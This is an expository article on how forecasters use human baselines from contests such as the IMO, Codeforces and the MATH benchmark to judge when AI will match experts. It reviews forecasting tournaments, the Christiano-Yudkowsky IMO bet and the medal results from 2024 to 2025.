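# Competition results as evidence for when AI will match human experts

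## What a human baseline is and how forecasters use one

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on a test that an AI system also takes, under stated conditions. Forecasters use human baselines to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, and many of these baselines come from contests. Two of the best known are the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for high-school students, and Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. When an AI system wins a medal or reaches a certain rank, forecasters gain a calibration point, which is a dated result they can compare with known human performance and use to set or revise an estimate. These forecasters include AI researchers, interested amateurs and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

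Contests suit this purpose because the organisers write new problems and vet them for originality, so a model released before the contest has probably not seen them. The organisers also announce the date well ahead, so a forecaster can make a prediction that can be checked on a known day. They fix the scoring rules before anyone competes, and hundreds or thousands of people attempt the same problems. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used these features to build a running evaluation. They tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, as soon as they could after each contest.

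### From a score to expert ability

Using contest results to forecast when AI will reach expert level requires three inferences. The forecaster estimates when an AI system will reach a given score. They then judge whether that score equals human performance, which depends on who the people were and how they worked. Finally, they judge transfer, the degree to which success in a contest goes with success at research or professional work. Expert level means performing as well as skilled professionals do at their own work, so a contest result is evidence of it only to the extent that transfer holds.

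Forecasters can predict AI benchmark scores accurately and still misjudge what follows from them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. But the same people underestimated revenue, which is a crude sign of usefulness. They forecast a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

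Forecasters also have some of their sharpest disagreements about transfer. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think we can learn from benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) about progress towards human-level AI. Two people who differ in this way could agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do an expert's job.

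### Kinds of baseline

The most familiar contest baseline is the medal threshold, the lowest score that earned a given medal among that year's human contestants. The threshold varies with the difficulty of the problems, and it doesn't show which problems a contestant solved. In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated all five easy to medium, while the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. The medal therefore gave little information about how the models would do on problems between those levels. It also compares the models with talented teenagers, and scoring well in a contest is different from a mathematician's daily work.

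A rating measures a contestant's skill on a numerical scale, based on results against opponents or problems of known strength. The programming contest site Codeforces rates both contestants and problems, and a contestant rated 1500 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1500 at first sight. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated OpenAI's o1-mini model at 1578, above nearly 90% of the site's human participants. Those participants are contest entrants, a different population from working programmers. Each model had up to eight attempts at a problem, with the usual penalty for failed ones, but unlike the humans it received no time penalty, because Quan and colleagues assumed it answered within the first minute.

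Some evaluators set a baseline by hiring experts to attempt tasks within a time limit. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the area. At least two people then attempted each task with equal time and computing power, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is closer to professional work than a medal is, but the number of people is small, and the best of two attempts depends heavily on who made them. The time limit also matters, since an expert who trails an AI system after a day might lead after a month. The time people need can also serve as a scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

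Open research problems have no group of test-takers, so a forecaster may instead use the time until somebody first solved the problem. That figure reflects the fastest or luckiest person and leaves out how many people tried. If a problem stayed open for twenty years, hundreds of specialists may have failed to solve it, or only a few people may have tried.

"Human level" can refer to different groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the baseline. A system could comfortably beat that sample and still be far below expert level.

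### How carefully evaluators measure people

Outside contests, human baselines are poorly documented. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out of its analysis because they are often unavailable or inconsistently measured, citing a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues. The most detailed figures come from tests in which a system answers questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced such tests. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, but readers cannot tell from the reports under what conditions people were tested.

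The conditions under which people are tested can determine whether a model beats them. Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 questions about pictures under four sets of conditions. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question scored 66.9%. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they scored 81.0%. On one of the ten benchmarks, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who saw the picture briefly, and 6 beat the people who had unlimited time.

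Those exact gaps may not hold in mathematics or programming, but the same question arises there. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and any difference between the human test and the AI test. A contest supplies much of this information because its organisers apply the same published rules to every entrant. The AI result is usually the weaker evidence in the comparison, since the AI's developer or evaluator often chooses how many attempts it gets and how long it may work.

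### Extrapolating a score with log-odds

A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a given score by extending the past trend. A straight line through rising percentages eventually passes 100%, which is impossible, so many forecasters work in log-odds. If a system solves a share *p* of the problems, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, called a logistic or sigmoid curve. It rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

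If the best score on a hypothetical test rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. Extending that trend as a straight line in log-odds means the odds keep quadrupling every year. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9:1, so the forecast reaches it log 9 / log 4 = 1.58 years, or about 19 months, after the 50% mark. A straight line in percentages would reach 90% after 16 months and 100% after 20, whereas the log-odds line takes more than three years to reach 99%.

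The calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. Faulty questions can lower the real ceiling, which greatly affects forecasts of scores near it. If the invented test topped out at 92%, the odds would be *p*/(0.92 − *p*), and the same two observations would put 90% about 30 months after the 50% mark instead of 19. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to the best scores on five well-known benchmarks. A logistic curve fitted best on only two, with estimated ceilings of 94% and 92%, and a straight line fitted better on two others. Each fit used seven to ten data points, too few to determine the curve's shape.

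The method's record is mixed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used S-curves to predict the best scores of January 2026. The table compares its predictions with the median forecasts from the survey of 421 people and with the results that Epoch AI recorded.

| Benchmark | S-curve forecast | Median survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
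| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The S-curve and crowd forecasts had similar errors on the first two tests, but the crowd forecast was far more accurate on RE-Bench. The S-curve forecast came with a warning that it left out gains from letting models compute for longer, which may explain part of the shortfall.

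Forecasters who use an S-curve can also predict a slowdown too soon, since growth that must slow eventually may still continue for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to a well-known graph of AI capabilities in early 2026 and predicted its future path, but the next model did not follow that path.

### Updating a belief with Bayes' rule

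Forecasters can use extrapolation to estimate when AI will reach a given score. They can use Bayes' rule to decide how far a result should shift a belief about something else, such as whether AI will match professional mathematicians within five years. The new odds of the belief equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

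Suppose a forecaster gives that belief a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an AI system then wins a gold medal. She thinks an AI system had a 60% chance of winning one by now if the belief is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her new odds are 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

The arithmetic of updating a forecast is easy, but estimating the likelihood ratio is hard. A result that was likely either way has a ratio near 1 and should change a forecast very little. Epoch AI in effect made this criticism of the 2025 gold medals when it argued that earlier systems could already solve problems of that difficulty, so the medals mostly showed better reliability. One safeguard is to write down before the contest what each outcome would mean. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* does this, separating results that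 would generate hype from results that would be new information.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice, because contest results are seldom independent. Balunovic and colleagues found that three American mathematics competitions ranked models in much the same order, with correlations above 80%. Krakauer found that a single statistical factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. If a second medal, in another contest, also had a ratio of 3 and were independent of the first, the odds would rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. But a forecaster who already knows one score can largely predict the next, so the second medal should have a ratio much closer to 1.

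### Saturation, contamination and test-time compute

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get *R*. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), and they counted a value of 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 were private. Models can pass the human baseline before a test is saturated, because their scores may still differ clearly from one another. Once a test is saturated, its scores can no longer show when further progress happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places results from many tests on one scale to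 get around this.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It lets a model recall an answer that a human contestant had to work out. To detect it, Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad, using human entrants' scores as a baseline to correct for any change in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the older exam than the difference in difficulty would explain, and one scored about 40 points higher. New problems reduce the risk of contamination but don't remove it. The same team found eight problems from the 2025 exam online in similar form, though these were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results.

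Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on a problem while answering, including repeated attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Scores rose by 11.7 points on average, but the results varied widely and covered only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual limit was already high, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Scores also depend on the harness, the program around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and combines or checks its attempts. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore treats a success rate as belonging to a particular combination of model, harness, budget and task conditions. When Balunovic and colleagues ran publicly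 available models on the 2025 IMO, their harness had each model write 32 proofs per answer and judge a knockout tournament to pick the best. GPT-5 came first with 38% of the points, short of a bronze medal. A grader who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

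## The MATH test and the forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, turned problems from school mathematics contests into an AI test named MATH. A few months later one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, offered prizes for predicting how fast models would improve on it. The best score then rose in under a year by about as much as forecasters had expected in four years. Models now score close to the maximum, so the scores below are out of date. But the forecasters recorded their probabilities beforehand, so anyone can check how wrong they were and consider what they should have learned.

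### The dataset and its human baseline

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American contests for school students, including the AIME. They set aside 5,000 for testing and the other 7,500 for training. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. AIME problems are level 5, while the first few questions of a contest for younger pupils are often level 1.

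A program marks each problem by comparing the model's boxed final answer with the boxed answer at the end of the official solution. It ignores spaces and missing units, and it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Only the final answer counts, so a model can earn full credit for a correct answer after faulty reasoning, and no problem requires a proof.

For a human baseline, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who had an hour and did all calculations by hand. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved 8 of the 20, or 40%. A student with mixed feelings about the subject solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The other two, one who had competed several times in the US olympiad and one who had won three IMO gold medals, solved 18 each, or 90%. The medallist's mistakes were all arithmetic slips.

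This comparison is rough, as Hendrycks and colleagues said. With only 20 problems, a score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%, and a score of 8 with a rate of about 22% to 61%. Steinhardt later approximated expert performance as 90%, a figure based on two students' answers in a single hour. Hendrycks and colleagues thought an expert with enough time would solve every problem.

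The best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 6.9% of the problems. They estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the existing trend continued. Their GPT-2 results give roughly the same figure. The score rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size, so another 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, had fewer than 10^12 parameters, so they concluded that progress on MATH would probably need new algorithms.

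### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's contest ran on the forecasting site Hypermind from August to the end of September 2021. Entrants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the more distant dates. Entrants submitted probability distributions as well as single figures, so Steinhardt could check both how accurate and how confident they had been.

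According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. They expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double from 2021, when the score was 6.9%, but the odds rose nearly fourteenfold. The result was far outside their 90% credible interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer, and nearly matched the 52% they had forecast for 2025.

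The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, though by less than on MATH. They predicted 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%, again outside their 90% interval. The result on a video recognition test was slightly above the forecast. On the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, progress was slower than they expected.

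The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. As Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best published score at closing would still have been 6.9%, and the same forecast would have been about six points too high. Anyone who predicts a record for a fixed date is partly predicting when a laboratory will publish. But models had improved by more than the published record showed. When Google's researchers tested a publicly available OpenAI model for comparison, it scored 19.1%, already above the forecast.

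### What drove the jump

The record came from a model named Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that solved 8.8% of the MATH problems. They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas intact, which raised the score to 33.6%. The remaining 16.7 points came from majority voting, in which Minerva generated 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. Voting helps because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the correct answer tends to recur more often than any particular wrong one.

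Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not solve MATH, but they overestimated how long a remedy would take. A Minerva model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1% without voting, well above the general PaLM model more than 60 times its size. In 2021 they had found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering. A year later Minerva relied on written working, helped by better training data and by prompting and voting methods that other researchers had since published. A trend line based on the sizes of 2021 models could not have predicted these changes.

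Minerva scored between the two weakest students in the human baseline, but it had 64 attempts at each problem, while the students had about three minutes and gave one answer. With a single attempt, Minerva scored below the student who did not like mathematics.

### What Steinhardt concluded about the forecasters

Steinhardt judged that the forecasters had done poorly, but better than he would have and probably better than the typical machine learning researcher. He had been surprised in 2021 that they expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025. He also considered whether the contest had been a bad one, since the average payout was only about $80 a person for each benchmark, Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a distribution could be, and the entrants may have lacked skill.

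Steinhardt found these excuses insufficient, because other forecasts missed as well. Eli Lifland's distribution for MATH in 2022 made the result look even less likely than the crowd's did, and Lifland had not run into the software's limit on that question. He still finished slightly above average, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast with no limits on its shape. Samotsvety gave a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

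One reader of Steinhardt's post offered a better explanation than lack of effort. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a determined attempt could achieve. The reader recalled Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had looked at how scores change in a benchmark's first year or two would have had reason to spread their probabilities much more widely.

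Steinhardt did better the following year. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) he compared the best MATH score of June 2023, 69.6%, with a forecast he had published in July 2022. The score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, below the median, so he had slightly overestimated progress, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists this among the underestimates. Hypermind's forecasters also had the MATH result within their range, but they again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and himself first, and Hypermind last.

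The 69.6% figure covers only models working without a calculator. A version of GPT-4 that could run programs had reached 84.3% by August 2023. The organisers excluded such results because the six students worked by hand, and because a short program can solve many AIME problems by trying all thousand possible answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger tournament was already under way when Google published Minerva. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with many nearer-term events. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the short run accurately tend to hold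 particular views about the long run.

Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and revised their forecasts. After that they saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, since nobody can check the real answer for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the others will forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

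The experts were an unusual group. One commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Only five to nine AI specialists answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive, so the experts' figures on AI may rest on a handful of people.

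The tournament's MATH question was about 2024. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, although some may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again. By the end, both the superforecasters and the AI experts knew about the surprise of 2022, but their forecasts were still too low. The AI experts' final median was 80%, while the best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

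By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio, experts to superforecasters |
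|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Both groups gave even lower probabilities to an AI gold medal at the IMO by 2025. The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' judgement. The product of the three ratios is about 17, but that overstates the evidence because the same general advance in language models raised all three scores.

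Over the whole set of questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. In climate technology, too, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but there they were wrong. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

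Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

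On MATH, by contrast, a forecaster who assumed no change after June 2022 would have been 44 points too low by the start of 2025. A straight line in log-odds through the June 2022 and June 2023 results comes much closer, giving about 89% for that date. But forecasters in 2021 had only a few scores, all below 7% and all from models tested at about the same time, so they had almost no trend to extend.

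### What the surprise justified

Minerva's result gave forecasters good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks, but it is harder to say how much it should have changed their forecasts of when AI would reach expert-level mathematics. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that scores on new benchmarks usually rise much faster than people expect. She gives a score of 50% by June 2022 a 10% chance if this is true and a 1% chance if it is false. After the result, Bayes' rule raises her 20% to 71%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will match professional mathematicians by 2035. The same score would have surprised her either way, so she might give it a 3.6% chance if AI will match them by then and a 2.6% chance if it won't. Her 20% then rises only to 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a very surprising score can be weak evidence about when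 AI will match experts.

The human baseline suggests that the second update should be small. A doctoral student in computer science scored 40%, while an olympiad medallist scored 90%, so the test seems to measure practice at contest problems more than fitness for research. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a model scoring 40% would be impressive, and the practical consequence they mentioned was cheating on homework. Research mathematicians also have to choose their problems and write proofs that others can check, which MATH does not test.

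There is a good argument that some forecasters should have updated more, depending on why they expected expert-level mathematics to be far off. Many people in 2021 thought language models could not carry out several steps of reasoning without some new algorithmic idea. Within about a year models could do so, mostly because of more mathematical text and repeated sampling. Forecasters who had chosen a distant date for that reason should have brought it forward substantially. Those who thought the hard part was finding new ideas or sustaining a project for months had learned much less.

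The tournament's long-range forecasts closed four months after Minerva's release and still put advanced AI decades away. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports median dates for "advanced AI" of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The definition required a system to pass a two-hour adversarial conversation test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game quickly. It did not mention research mathematics. The tournament's accuracy scores cannot settle whose long-range views deserve more trust, because the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

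MATH alone makes the case for always expecting faster progress look stronger than it is, even for benchmarks. A review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. It is easier to defend widening the probability ranges for new tests with very low scores than predicting faster progress in general.

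Eventually, a high score on MATH did not even indicate how well a model would do in harder contests. In *RIMO*, Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) rewrote 335 olympiad problems so that each had a single whole number as its answer, and gave them to ten models released in 2024 and 2025. Four of the models had scored about 90% on MATH, within two points of one another. On the olympiad problems, those four scored from 16% to 63%, and GPT-4o, which had scored only 65% on MATH, beat two of them.

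## The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs, whereas the MATH benchmark checks only final answers. The best-known forecasts from 2021 and 2022 put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at between 2% and 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold threshold in July 2025, and AI systems achieved perfect scores a year later. The implications of those scores for research mathematics are less clear, because a medal depends on which problems are set and how well students do on them.

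### The contest and its human baseline

The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow each country up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and still at school. On each of two consecutive days, they work alone on a paper of three problems, with four and a half hours to finish. They may bring writing and drawing instruments but no books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose the problems, and a jury of team leaders chooses six from a shortlist.

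Each of the six solutions earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42. Evan Chen (2025), who has been a grader, writes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the graders first solve the problem themselves and write a scheme that sets the points for partial progress, before seeing any students' work. The graders and each team's leaders then read the work separately and meet to agree on a score. According to Epoch AI, a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point.

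The jury sets the medal thresholds after marking. About half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Because these shares are nearly fixed, the thresholds rise when students find the paper easy and fall when they find it hard. The thresholds in the table come from the IMO's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The last column shows the medal that 28 points, the score for four complete solutions, would earn.

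| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Medal for 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 | Gold |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 | Bronze |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 | Silver |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | Silver |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | Silver |

Even among these contestants, few can solve the hardest problems, usually the third on each paper. The software company Cline reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) that the median contestant in 2026 scored 16, with full marks on problems 1 and 4 and no more than 2 points on any other. Britain came equal eighth of 117 countries that year, though only one of its six team members scored 7 points on problem 3 and the other five scored 1 or 0.

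### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how abruptly it would arrive. In a November 2021 debate, they looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed and settled on the IMO. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

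The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for a gold-winning AI. The Grand Challenge also required developers to make the system open source before the contest's first day. Yudkowsky rejected that condition because a capable system might exist without anyone publishing it. He forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

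The stake was credit as a forecaster, which Christiano measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men gave to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or 1.095, and Christiano would gain only 0.13 bits. These figures treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, as Christiano did after inviting him to name a higher number.

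Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A reader objected that this was far too much, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was an unreasonable rule for observers.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His odds would go from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. Combined with his 8% forecast, this implies that he gave a gold medal a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6.4% if it was not. By the same arithmetic, four contests without a gold should have lowered his probability of transformative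 AI only from 25% to 23.7%.

He said a bronze or silver medal, which he thought had perhaps a 20% chance, would not change his views, and a gold would change them less if the AI had not solved the hardest problem. He gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve that problem in any of the four years. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

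One reader of the post, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, had already described how a machine might win a medal by luck. He argued that specialised solvers could handle so many of the 2015 IMO problems that a dedicated program might have scored 35 points while remaining nowhere near able to solve problem 6. Christiano agreed that 2015 was a favourable year, and noted that the bet gave AI four chances of getting another.

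### What other forecasters expected

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast when AI would win gold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% probability and experts gave it 8.6%. The table compares their surprise with Christiano's and Yudkowsky's, measured as the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that each gave to a gold medal by 2025.

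| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |

The experts outscored the superforecasters by 1.9 bits, almost twice Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano. But all four forecasts were that gold was unlikely. An event with a 16% chance happens about one time in six, so this single result cannot show that Yudkowsky's figure was too low. It is much stronger evidence against the superforecasters' 2.3%, especially since they had also been more surprised than the experts by the results on MATH.

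Some people outside the tournament gave higher odds. One reader of Christiano's post put the chance at 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view, so that winning would have been better evidence about his judgement.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question with a stricter condition, that the AI be open source. In October 2025, three months after the first gold-level scores, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) showed an estimate of 15 August 2026 from 296 forecasters. The two systems that had scored gold did not count because neither was open source. A comparison of that date with the bet has to allow for the time between a laboratory's first success and the release of a system that others can run.

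### 2024: silver after days of computation

Google DeepMind announced the first medal-level score by an AI in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It used two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the only geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. One of these three problems took minutes and the others up to three days, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). Together the systems scored 28 points, one short of gold.

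People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof, unlike the students, did not have to interpret ordinary mathematical prose. The translations did not include the answers, even where a problem asked for an unknown number. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who helped assess the solutions for DeepMind, explained that for these problems the system generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and worked on a shortlist.

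AlphaProof's most impressive result was its solution to problem 6, which very few students solved. The problem gives one property of a function and asks for a proof that another follows. A human solver would build up a series of general facts about the function. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, producing what Epoch AI describes as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders resembled AlphaProof's.

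Both problems that AlphaProof failed to solve were combinatorics, where contestants need less background knowledge and more invention. In one, a snail has to cross a grid containing hidden monsters, and the contestant must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. Christiano's second forecast concerns the hardest problem. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof, calls problem 6 the contest's most difficult. However, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the hardest under Christiano's rule was problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve.

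### 2025: gold within the time limit

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI argued that a gold medal for AlphaProof might show nothing new, because a favourable set of problems could let the system grind out five solutions as it had ground out problem 6. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it from that scenario. A gold medal for a general language model would show that such models had become better at writing proofs, which would help mathematicians but not clearly do more. The most informative result would be a creative solution, since it would suggest that AI could work outside the patterns in its training data. Epoch AI said that only reading the proofs could show whether a solution was creative.

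The gold-level scores came from language models. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and OpenAI announced one for an experimental model. Both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both finished within the students' time limit. Each solved the first five problems, failed problem 6 and scored 35. Of the 630 students, 72 won gold and five had perfect scores.

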